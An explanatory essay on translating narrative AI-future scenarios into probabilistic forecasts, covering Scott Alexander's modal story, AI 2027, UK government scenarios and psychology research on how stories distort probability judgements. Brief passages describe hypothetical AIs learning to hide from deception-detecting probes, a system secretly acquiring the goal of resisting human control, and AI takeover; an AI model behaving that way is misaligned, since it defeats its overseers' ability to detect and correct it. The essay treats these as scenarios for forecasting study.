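# Relating narrative scenarios of AI's future to probabilistic forecasts

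## What a scenario says and what a forecast says

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, usually told as a story. A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to a defined event, or a probability distribution to a measurable quantity. Writers on the future of artificial intelligence produce both. For example, "AI becomes able to do most office work in 2031, and by the end of that decade it holds most office jobs" is a short scenario. "There is a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034" is a forecast.

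In *Claim*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, Vipul Naik observed that scenarios become more common as the time horizon lengthens, in fields such as energy, transport and climate. Scenario analysts write several detailed futures, keep the predictable elements the same in all of them, vary the critical uncertainties, and look for early signs of which future is arriving. Forecasters make predictions that anyone can score later. To compare an AI scenario with the range that forecasters expect, a reader has to translate the scenario into predictions of this kind.

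### The vocabulary of forecasts

A key variable is a quantity or condition that differs between possible futures. Three recur in writing about AI. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Institutional competence is how well companies and governments recognise and manage the risks of AI. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI governance, defines a scenario as a combination of values for such variables, often with a narrative added.

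In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and puts the chance of it at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The median is the value with half the probability on each side, here 2034. A percentile is the value below which a given share of the distribution lies, so 2027 is the 25th percentile. The mode is the single most likely value. In Alexander's modal story, AGI arrives in 2031, three years before the median. The mode normally comes before the median in forecasts of arrival dates, because an event can arrive decades later than expected but only a few years earlier.

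A conditional forecast is a forecast of one thing assuming another is true. Given companies' present effort on safety, Alexander sees a 20% chance that the first AIs too powerful for humans to stop would want to eliminate humanity. If companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives encourage, the figure would be 50%.

A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of values of several variables, so it also shows how the variables depend on one another. It can be built from conditional forecasts, because the probability of two things together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. If unstoppable AIs spare humanity, for example, Alexander sees a 30% chance of some other permanent loss of human potential, such as a lasting tyranny. Assuming these AIs would do what they want, the chance that humanity survives but suffers such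 a loss is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%, where 0.8 is the chance that they spare humanity.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred AI milestones, about seventy of them happen. The Brier score is a fuller measure of accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. A 70% forecast that a new model will be released scores 0.09 if it is released and 0.49 if it is not, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. Convergence Analysis cites a score of 0.207 for yes-or-no questions about AI on Metaculus, a platform that pools its users' forecasts. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who answered every question with 71% or 29% would expect about the same score, which is better than guessing but leaves a lot of uncertainty.

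### Why a story and a forecast do not compare directly

The probability that a whole detailed story will come true is always close to zero. Twenty claims that are each 90% likely, given the ones before, have a joint probability of 12%, and a full-length story contains hundreds. Robert Fildes, in *Scenarios, strategic conversations, and forecasting* (2022), made the general point that the events and trends in a story have their own probabilities and their combination is inevitably improbable. People often judge otherwise, an error that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised the same objection to AI 2027, a widely read scenario from 2025. He allowed only a very small probability that events would go exactly as described, and complained that the scenario gave no likelihoods for alternatives. His complaint about the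 missing likelihoods is harder to answer than the low probability, which is true of every detailed story, including the one that eventually happens.

Convergence Analysis describes a study in which Kilian and colleagues listed 14 variables with 47 possible values between them. These combine into 15,116,544 distinct scenarios, each still far less detailed than a story with characters and dates. Many of these futures are alike in everything that matters. A story in which developers lose control of an AI in March gives the same warning as one in which they lose it in September, and a forecaster can think such a loss of control is likely while giving almost no probability to either story.

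Stories also tend to contain fewer shocks than real events do. Suppose that ten independent shocks, such as a war over Taiwan or a tariff on chips, each have a 10% chance of happening. The most likely combination, at 35%, is that none of them happens, which is nine times as likely as any particular future with exactly one shock. But there is a 65% chance that at least one happens. A writer who picks the most plausible next step at every point therefore describes a future without shocks, which is the most likely single future but probably won't happen. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that shocks can slow AI down by more than they can speed it up. A story that follows the most likely path therefore usually shows AI advancing faster than its author's median forecast.

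Vague wording also makes scenarios hard to compare with forecasts. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of all occupations was 2116. A story in which "AI overtakes humanity" in 2050 is three years later than the first median and 66 years earlier than the second. Estimates of how long takeoff will last also depend on the definition. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, and gives a 50% chance that this takes less than three years. Alexander starts at 90% of knowledge-work jobs, stops when AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, and has a median of four years.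 These estimates can't be compared directly because they cover different stretches of progress.

Finally, many forecasts assume a condition that may not hold in the scenario. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Project explains that its dates now assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Its forecast therefore doesn't apply to a scenario in which governments slow AI down.

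### From a story to a scenario class

The remedy is to replace the story with a scenario class, meaning the set of all futures that share its main features. The first step is to list the story's claims. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for a long narrative essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

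Each claim then becomes a value of a key variable. Alexander's modal story is a useful example because Alexander also gives distributions for its variables. In the story, AGI arrives in 2031, and AI does more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. Around the same time, a superintelligence emerges that could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a year, given labs and factories. At about the start of the 2040s, humans lose any plausible chance of stopping a hostile AI. In the table, "late 2030s" is treated as 2038 and the last date as 2040, and percentiles are linearly interpolated between Alexander's figures.

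| Variable | Value in the story | Alexander's 25% and 50% points | Approximate percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of AGI | 2031 | 2027 and 2034 | 39th |
| From AGI to AI doing half of knowledge-work jobs | 7 years | 3 and 10 years | 39th |
| From AGI to superintelligence | 7 years | 2 and 10 years | 41st |
| From AGI to the point where humans cannot stop a hostile AI | 9 years | 3 and 10 years | 46th |

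On every line the story is somewhat faster than the median, as one would expect of a modal story. The two also differ in scope, because the story concerns half of all jobs while the forecast covers only knowledge work. Anyone who translates a real scenario has to choose how to handle such mismatches and should write those choices down.

The next step is to remove decorative details, which are those that could change without affecting the rest of the story. In Alexander's companion story about safety, automated researchers build probes that detect deception in AIs, some AIs learn to hide from the probes, and the probes win. The order in which the researchers take up their projects is decorative, but whether the probes win affects the rest of the story, since Alexander treats the opposite result as an obvious variation with a much worse ending.

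What remains needs boundaries. One possible class for the first story is "AGI after 2027 but by 2034, and superintelligence two to ten years later". Alexander's figures give each half a 25% chance. The probability of both is about 6% if the halves are independent, and could be anywhere from zero to 25% if they are not. So even a class built around an author's favourite story can be fairly improbable when its boundaries are tight. Widening them to AGI between 2027 and 2045 and superintelligence two to fifty years later raises the probability to 25%, again assuming independence, but the class then includes worlds that have little in common.

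The classes must also be mutually exclusive for their probabilities to add up to 100%. Published scenarios often overlap. In *AI Scenarios 2030*, the UK's Government Office for Science describes its five narratives as not mutually exclusive and expects the real future to mix elements of each.

The last step is to ask forecasters how probable the class is and where the story falls, as a percentile, on each variable. The probability shows how much attention worlds of this kind deserve, and the percentiles show in what ways the story is unusual.

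### Extreme on several variables at once

Percentiles on separate variables do not by themselves determine how rare the combination is. A story might have AGI arrive earlier than in 80% of futures and takeoff happen faster than in 80% of futures. The share of futures at least this extreme on both counts depends on the chance of such a fast takeoff given such an early arrival. The middle rows of this table assume that both variables follow a bell curve.

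| Relation between early arrival and fast takeoff | Chance of fast takeoff, given early arrival | Futures at least as extreme on both |
|---|---|---|
| They never occur together | 0% | 0% |
| Correlation of −0.5 | 4% | 0.8% |
| Independent | 20% | 4% |
| Correlation of +0.5 | 44% | 9% |
| They always occur together | 100% | 20% |

The same pair of percentiles can therefore describe one future in five, or fewer than one in a hundred. The range widens with more variables. If a story is at the 80th percentile on five independent variables, only one future in 3,125 is at least as extreme on all five, but the figure is still one in five if a single cause drives them all.

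For AI, forecasters dispute whether an earlier arrival makes a fast takeoff more or less likely. The AI Futures Project simulated many possible courses of AI development. It classed a takeoff as aggressive if each doubling of AI's boost to research took at most about 70% as long as the one before. Aggressive takeoffs made up 17% of all runs, but 35% of the runs in which AI reached superhuman coding ability in 2027. In the model, some assumptions speed up progress both before and after that milestone. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* also predicts a slower takeoff if full automation of AI research comes as late as 2045. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, is unsure, reasoning that the world will have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by a later date, which might make a late takeoff extremely fast. If so, a scenario with an early and fast takeoff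 is less likely than the simulations suggest. Separate percentiles for arrival date and takeoff speed can't show how the two are related, so forecasters have to estimate how likely a fast takeoff is for a given arrival date.

### The dispute over single scenarios

Not everyone agrees that such stories should be written. In the comments under L Rudolf L's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), an essay on the economics of AI, one participant was reluctant to settle a disagreement by writing out a scenario. They pictured the future as a cloud of possibilities that gets harder to map further ahead. A detailed story would misrepresent that view by suggesting confidence in one particular model of events.

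Another participant answered that the point of scenarios is to help people reason, not that the path is predictable. People often reason better about a specific story, and trying to write one sometimes shows that a view has left out an important consideration or rests on an implausible assumption. For example, this participant could not think of a sensible story in which power passes very quickly from humans to AIs without a forcible takeover, and wanted the sceptic to tell one so that the two of them could find the step on which they disagreed. A third participant said they loved scenario forecasting and also saw the future as a wide array of uncertain possibilities. Both sides therefore accept uncertainty, but they disagree about how a story affects the people who write and read it.

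There is some evidence that stories expose gaps. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes an attempt to write a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. The writers noticed that a robust agreement would require ways to verify compliance, and that much of the technology did not yet exist. They added a crash programme for verification earlier in the story and changed their current policy priorities. Stories also prompt critics to write their own. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, hoped its detail would have this effect, and Lunt responded with his own version in *My AI Predictions for 2027*.

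The same AI Futures Project post concedes much of the sceptic's case. Readers can't tell which parts of a narrative its writers are sure of, because nobody writes "then, with 38% probability, the government nationalises AI". Concrete detail can make writers more confident while they are still confused about the parts they covered only briefly, and they can fix on their best guess even when it is not very likely. Fildes is harsher, and worries that the better the story, the more people believe it, whatever its merits. He cites a study of the Syrian refugee crisis by Wicke and colleagues, in which participants wrote scenarios that also yielded forecasts. Better scenarios did not produce more accurate forecasts. This is one result, and Fildes calls it surprising, but it is a reason not to treat how well a scenario is written as evidence of its accuracy. It does not settle whether scenarios help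 people choose what to forecast.

Convergence Analysis recommends scenarios partly for that purpose. Naik went further and wanted most of the effort to go into them, arguing that dates from experts who have not thought the question through offer only false precision. A commenter asked why anyone should have to choose between scenarios and forecasts, and for the near future there is no good reason to. The sceptic's complaint applies to a story that stands alone, and most of it is answered once the story comes with a class, a probability and a set of percentiles. The complaint is stronger for the distant future, where forecasters may not know which variables matter and so have no distribution on which to place the story. But a forecast made in that position has the same defect and is less likely to reveal it than a scenario, since the missing verification technology came to light because someone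 had to write what happened next.

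## What imagining scenarios does to probability judgements

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how a story about an event changes the probability people assign to it. In a typical experiment, one group judges the probability of an event, another judges the same event with a story attached, and the experimenters compare the average estimates. The comparison can show that people's estimates contradict one another even when nobody knows the true probability.

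### Adding a cause to an event

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 undergraduates about Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, with a philosophy degree and a history of anti-nuclear protest. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. When the experimenters left out Linda's personality and history, almost everyone avoided the error. The students seem to have judged how well each answer fitted the description rather than how probable it was.

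Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways of ruling out the possibility that the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case they made no mistake. They asked 119 other students to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they changed the simpler statement to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% made the error. When they offered a hypothetical $10 bet on one of the statements, 56% did. The only group that mostly avoided the error was graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, and 36% of them still made it.

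In the version closest to scenario writing, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The geometric mean was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The two events together cannot be more probable than the suspension alone, yet their average estimate was more than three times as high. In a similar test, 245 Canadian students gave a probability of 2.2% to a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1% to a flood of that size caused by an earthquake in California.

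Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely it is that both will happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance to an invasion of Poland, and a 20% chance to a break in relations if the invasion happens. The probability of the whole story is 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4%. But the 20% comes to mind more readily, so the forecaster's estimate for the whole story rises from the joint probability towards the conditional forecast.

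The two Istanbul groups were inconsistent, but the result doesn't show which was further from the truth. Perhaps the forecasters who saw only the bare event had overlooked Poland, and 0.14% was too low. In that case, the other group would have learned something useful from the story about the chance of a diplomatic break, even though they overestimated the probability of the story itself. A reader can keep the useful part by re-estimating the probability of the bare event after reading the story. The new estimate has to be at least as high as the one for the story.

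A cause may raise a scenario's apparent probability most when readers would not have thought of it themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave 171 students a profile of a businessman under police investigation and asked them to rank possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. The share was 50% when the finding added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. In their other problems of this type, a motive tended to make an act seem more probable if it explained the act well, seemed fairly likely in itself and did not come to mind immediately. Because an obvious story teaches readers little, scenario writers look for causes with these qualities.

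People also misjudge longer chains of events. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked people for the probability that three independent events would all happen. Fewer than half consistently rated the combination as no more likely than its least likely event, and as a group they greatly overestimated the combination's probability.

Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so their percentages don't measure how often people make such errors in ordinary life. They also found that small changes to a question could prevent most of the errors. In one set of experiments, students estimated how many men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had a heart attack. The error was to give a higher figure for the second group.

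| How the students answered | Students | Share making the error |
|---|---|---|
| In percentages | 147 | 65% |
| In percentages, after estimating the share of men over 55 | 159 | 31% |
| As a number of men out of 100 | 117 | 25% |
| As a number out of 100, after estimating how many were over 55 | 360 | 11% |

Both changes are easy to apply to a scenario. One can ask in how many of 100 possible futures AI research becomes fully automated, and in how many of the same 100 it becomes fully automated and an AI takeover follows, instead of asking how probable the takeover story is. It is then easy to see that the second group of futures is part of the first. The effect might be weaker for AI than for heart attacks, since 100 men are easier to picture than 100 futures.

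### Imagining and explaining an outcome

A story can make its ending seem more likely even when it gives no new cause for that ending. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict a major bowl invitation, but the two groups' predictions of the team's win-loss record did not differ.

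In both experiments, Carroll also asked some students to explain the outcome they had imagined, but this made no further difference. Earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event makes it seem more likely because people build causal links to it. Carroll offers the simpler explanation that people treat an event as probable when it is easy to picture. If this is right, a vivid story with weak reasoning could change readers' probability estimates about as much as a well-argued one. However, the football result suggests a limit, because imagining a good season changed a prediction about one memorable event but not the more routine forecast.

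Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments in which people explained or imagined a possibility, and concluded that doing so makes them more confident that it is true. Koehler's explanation was that people temporarily assume the possibility is true and check how well it accounts for the evidence. This changes how they see the problem, weigh evidence and look for information, in ways that favour that possibility over the alternatives. Any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true should have this effect, and writing a scenario is such a task. A scenario writer may spend months assuming that AGI arrives in 2027 and working out what would follow. The experiments were much shorter, so they can't show whether the effect grows with time or whether a long effort turns up enough difficulties to cancel it.

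### Listing the parts of an event

Scenarios also split broad possibilities into specific ones, which psychologists call unpacking. In an experiment discussed in *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994), people put the probability that a death in the United States is from natural causes at 58%. Others judged the same category in three parts, giving 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attacks and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%.

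Support theory explains this by attaching probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of a possibility is its own support divided by the total for it and its alternative:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s stands for support. The theory's main assumption is that a broad description usually has less support than its parts have in total, because people forget some of the parts or give them little attention. Suppose that three mutually exclusive futures each have a support of 1, but that any two of them have a support of only 1.4 when lumped together as "something else". Someone who judges one future against "something else" gives it a probability of 1 / 2.4, or 42%. If three people each judge a different future this way, their answers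 add up to 125%. If each had listed all three futures, each answer would have been 33%.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same pattern among doctors. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. The patient can have only one of these outcomes, but the probabilities add up to 164%. Each group also gave its outcome a higher probability than the frequencies in the medical literature would justify.

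Redelmeier and colleagues tested whether people exaggerate the probability of whatever an experimenter asks about. They asked half of a group of 149 medical students for the probability that the same patient would survive the hospital stay, and the other half for the probability that he would die. The answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. "Survive" and "die" are equally specific, so neither was favoured. The excess appears when people judge one specific possibility against several unnamed ones.

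Readers of a single AI scenario are often in this situation, comparing a detailed future with "anything else". The theory predicts that the detailed future will seem too probable. Dividing each probability by the total makes the set add up to 100%, and would turn the physicians' 69% into 42%. But this assumes that people exaggerated every possibility by the same proportion, and the experiment gives no reason to expect that.

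### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked the predictions of political and economic experts for almost 20 years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins, in a piece also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, writes that each expert rated three possible outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Experts who combine many small ideas and doubt grand theories, whom Tetlock called foxes, forecast better than those who explain most things with one big idea, whom he called hedgehogs.

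Tetlock also tried to improve the experts' judgement with scenario exercises. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* says these were meant to make people more open-minded by presenting several alternative scenarios before they began their analysis. One exercise started with the general possibility that Canada would break up and moved on to increasingly specific ones: Quebec secedes, the rest of the country fragments, the Maritime provinces cling to Ontario, and Alberta considers joining the United States.

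The exercise made the forecasts worse. The economist Bryan Caplan reports on Econlib (2006) that it led people to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen. Foxes who specialised in the subject were affected most. Hedgehogs avoided the mistake because they dismissed the strange possibilities. Tetlock's explanation was that the images are vivid, the plots are plausible, and keeping all the other possibilities in mind becomes tiring. Specialists may also find it easier to fill a story with convincing detail, which would explain why the foxes' knowledge did not protect them.

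In such an exercise, an expert can easily raise the probability of each kind of break-up and forget to lower the probability that Canada stays together. The total then exceeds 100%, as it did for the physicians in Tel Aviv. The Canadian stories are also nested, because Alberta's exit, as described, depends on Canada fragmenting. An expert should therefore give each further step a lower probability than the one before, even though the added detail makes it feel more real.

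The fact that Canada stayed together is weaker evidence against the exercise than it seems, because anyone who takes dramatic change seriously will score badly over a period in which little changes and might score well in a more turbulent one. But probabilities that total more than 100% are a mistake in any period, and the mistake can be detected without hindsight.

### Alternatives and overconfidence

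The same mechanisms can improve a judgement when they make neglected possibilities seem more likely. They could help correct substantial overconfidence. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) cite experiments in which people were wrong about 20% of the time when they said they were absolutely certain, and were willing to bet money on those answers.

Redelmeier and colleagues showed that listing more alternatives can lower the probability doctors give to a diagnosis. They told 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had the same list with appendicitis and two more diagnoses added. All knew that the patient had only one condition and that the figures should add up to 100%. "None of the above" received 50% in the short list, but the same possibilities received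 69% in the long list, where they were split into the three added diagnoses and "none of the above". The average probability of gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. Redelmeier and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the alternatives to a favoured hypothesis into specific possibilities to reduce overconfidence.

Sieck (2006) reports two experiments on a related remedy. People who evaluated each answer to a question independently were less confident, and less overconfident, than people who did not. Sieck attributes part of overconfidence to fixation on one option. In the Tel Aviv study, physicians who judged one outcome each were collectively far too confident. The results seem to conflict, but Sieck's participants considered all the options before stating their confidence in an answer, while each physician was asked about only one.

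### Scenario training in the Good Judgment Project

The largest test of whether people can learn to use scenarios well came from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams competed. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the winning team, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, mostly about world politics over the next month to a year. The team randomly assigned some volunteers to training and compared them with volunteers who had none.

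In the first year there were two kinds of training. Scenario training taught people to make probabilities add up, question their assumptions, identify the main causes, and work out the best and worst cases before setting a range that should contain the outcome 95% of the time. It also warned them against overcorrecting. Probability training covered base rates (how often similar events have happened), averaging several estimates, statistical models and common biases. The training took less than an hour a year, according to Collins in *Better forecasting*.

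Training improved accuracy in all four years. The project measured accuracy with a version of the Brier score that adds the squared errors for every possible answer, so its scores on yes-or-no questions are twice as high as under the definition given earlier. Random guessing would have scored 0.53 on the second year's questions. A forecaster who was 80% confident each time and right 80% of the time would score 0.32, roughly the middle of the field, and the best individual that year scored 0.14. Trained volunteers made more predictions per question, which explains part of their advantage, but Kokotajlo reports that training also improved accuracy directly.

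The project merged the two kinds of training after the first year, so the later gains can't be credited to scenarios alone. There is also some evidence that much of the improvement came from using base rates. The project asked trained forecasters which of the taught principles they had used in explaining each forecast. Only the use of comparison classes, or how often similar events have happened, had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. The forecasters chose their own methods, so this is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison.

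The result is compatible with Tetlock's earlier failure because the two treatments used scenarios in ways that had little in common. In the Canadian exercise, people followed a story into ever greater detail. The project's training began with the rule that probabilities must add up and used stories to find the limits of a range. A volunteer who imagines a best and a worst case has two stories that push their estimate in opposite directions. Tetlock has also had some success with stories about how past events could have turned out differently, which help people remember how uncertain the outcome was beforehand.

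### Conditions for using stories safely

The Canadian exercise showed that reading several stories does not by itself protect a forecaster. Reading several helps when the stories are mutually exclusive, together they cover every possibility, and their probabilities must total 100%. The doctors at Stanford worked under these conditions, so a new diagnosis could gain probability only if another lost it. When stories can overlap, such as one about an AI-driven recession and one about a war over chips, a forecaster can raise the probability of one without lowering that of another.

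Even when scenarios are mutually exclusive, the choice of which futures to split affects how probable they seem. Support theory predicts that readers will find catastrophe more probable if a set of AI scenarios has four different catastrophes and one good future than if it has one catastrophe and four good futures, although both sets cover the same ground. Brenner and Koehler argue in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* that packing alternatives together weakens the apparent evidence for them. Scenario writers can reduce the problem by describing the main outcomes in similar detail. Readers can also ask someone who hasn't seen the stories to judge the broad outcomes, and treat a large difference as a warning.

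Fixing a base rate before reading a scenario plausibly helps too, but the evidence is less direct. Tetlock advises starting from how often similar things have happened and then adjusting for the details of the case. A forecaster who writes down a number first can see how far the story has moved it and ask which new fact justifies the change. Someone who looks for a base rate afterwards may choose the comparison that suits the story. But none of the experiments above varied whether people chose a base rate before or after reading, so this is an inference from what is known about anchoring and comparison classes. The advice is also harder to follow for AI, where people disagree about what counts as a similar event. Kokotajlo accepts that base rates may be of little use for some questions about advanced AI, but notes that people often say this about political events and turn out to be wrong.

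No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to read AI scenarios and measured how their probabilities changed. The arguments over whether AI 2027 misled its readers therefore rest on older studies of other subjects. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), a recent study of unpacking, found that breaking a journey into its components raised people's estimates of its carbon emissions but had no direct effect on switching to another form of transport. In Redelmeier and colleagues' last experiment, by contrast, a longer list of possible diagnoses raised the share of medical students who would order a brain scan from 20% to 32%. An experiment on AI scenarios would need to measure both probability judgements and decisions, since a story could change what policymakers do by more or less than it changes their forecasts.

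## The UK government and OECD scenarios for AI in 2030

Governments use scenarios mainly to test policies, and usually publish them without probabilities. The practice came from military and corporate planning. Herman Kahn wrote scenarios of nuclear war in the 1950s at RAND, an American research organisation, and the oil company Shell took up the method around 1970. Pierre Wack's team at Shell described futures in which oil-producing countries restricted supply, so Shell's managers had already considered a shortage when one came in 1973. Wack wanted to change how managers understood the oil market, and he didn't need probabilities to do that. Shell's success made scenario planning famous, but one success among the many organisations that have used the method is weak evidence that it works.

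Three recent sets of AI scenarios follow this tradition. They come from the UK government, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich democracies) and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels.

### From 32 combinations to five stories

The UK and Brussels teams both used general morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s. An analyst lists the main variables of a problem, gives each a few possible values, and rules out inconsistent combinations.

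The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) developed its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) in 2023 and published them in April 2025. It began with 27 narrow uncertainties and grouped them into five broad ones: AI's capability, who owns and can access it, its safety, how widely people use it, and geopolitics. It then gave each broad uncertainty two extreme outcomes for 2030. For capability, the low extreme was AI that only responds to requests under human oversight, and the high extreme was an early form of AGI that sets its own goals and improves itself. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵, or 32, combinations.

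To shorten the list, the team tested each outcome against every outcome of the other uncertainties. This takes 40 comparisons, because there are ten pairs of uncertainties, each with four combinations of outcomes. Rejecting one combination removes eight of the 32 futures, since the other three uncertainties can take any values. This left 13 futures, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting.

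The team had already made judgements of probability at the comparison stage, when it removed combinations for being "particularly implausible" as well as for being incoherent. The vote then removed eight futures that had passed this plausibility test, so the five published scenarios cover only part of what the team thought could happen. The Government Office for Science also left out any largely benign future, because most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would require new policies.

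The Centre for Future Generations applied the method to nine yes-or-no variables, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. These have 512 combinations, and ruling out one pair of values for two of the variables removes 128 of them, or a quarter, however probable they are. The team dropped futures in which the United States and China race for AI supremacy without automated AI research, which it considered unrealistic. It also dropped futures in which anyone can download powerful models but nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, although it did not think these futures unlikely.

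The Centre for Future Generations grouped what remained into five scenarios with two endings each. *The future of AI* arranges them by whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control advanced AI.

### The 2026 revision

GO-Science rewrote its scenarios in June 2026. It merged two of the old ones and added a more hopeful one, Augmented Growth, to balance risks and opportunities. It also made labour displacement a separate uncertainty from adoption, since people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. This brought the number of uncertainties to six, and the office scored each from 1 to 5.

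| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, companies give AI little autonomy, and job losses are mostly among junior staff. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029. The leading system runs critical infrastructure and has secretly acquired the goal of resisting human control.

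The scores place each scenario within a range whose ends, 1 and 5, mark the edges of what the office considers plausible for 2030. This makes them a little like percentiles, but nobody has estimated how much probability lies below a 3. The scores are also rough. For example, Slow Burn has a 3 for distribution in the main text and a 2 in an annex.

Take-Off combines the highest capability with the lowest security. Its 2023 predecessor scored 4 for safety, which GO-Science lowered to 1, partly to include the themes of a scenario it had merged into Take-Off. The set therefore no longer includes a future in which AI surpasses experts at nearly everything and stays under control. To judge how dangerous a fast takeoff would be, a reader needs a forecast of how likely people are to lose control of AI if one happens. Take-Off can't provide that forecast, because GO-Science chose its combination of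 high capability and low security for the problems it raises.

### Why the probabilities would not add up

GO-Science treats the likelihood of its scenarios as outside the scope of its work. Any probabilities assigned to them need not add up to 100%, because the scenarios overlap and the world could move from one to another.

Suppose that in 2030 the world scores 1 for capability, 4 for distribution, 3 for security and 2 on each of the other three scales. This future differs from Slow Burn by five points in total and from Open Frontier by four. One forecaster might count it as both scenarios, and another as neither. If forecasters count such futures twice, the five scenarios' probabilities can total more than 100%, and if they leave them out, the total falls short. Many futures would raise this problem, because six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations.

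The scenarios also all assume no new action by the UK government, so that officials can test policies against them. This assumption is probably false, and the Government Office for Science itself called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. Any probabilities assigned to the scenarios would therefore be conditional on inaction. This matters more for British unemployment than for AI's capability, over which Britain has limited influence.

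A forecaster could remove the overlaps by assigning each combination to the scenario with the closest scores. The five classes would then be mutually exclusive and cover every combination, but their names could mislead. A future with Take-Off's scores except for a 4 in security would still belong to the Take-Off class, even though its AI is mostly under control.

The three capability trajectories beneath the scenarios are easier to assign probabilities to, because they are levels of a single variable and the world can be at only one of them on any given date. By 2030, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks if progress slows, matches most humans at most tasks if progress continues, and outperforms experts at virtually all tasks if progress takes off. A forecaster still has to decide where to put outcomes that these levels don't cover, such as AI that outperforms experts at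 70% of tasks or AI that stops improving today. After that, the probabilities must add up to 100%.

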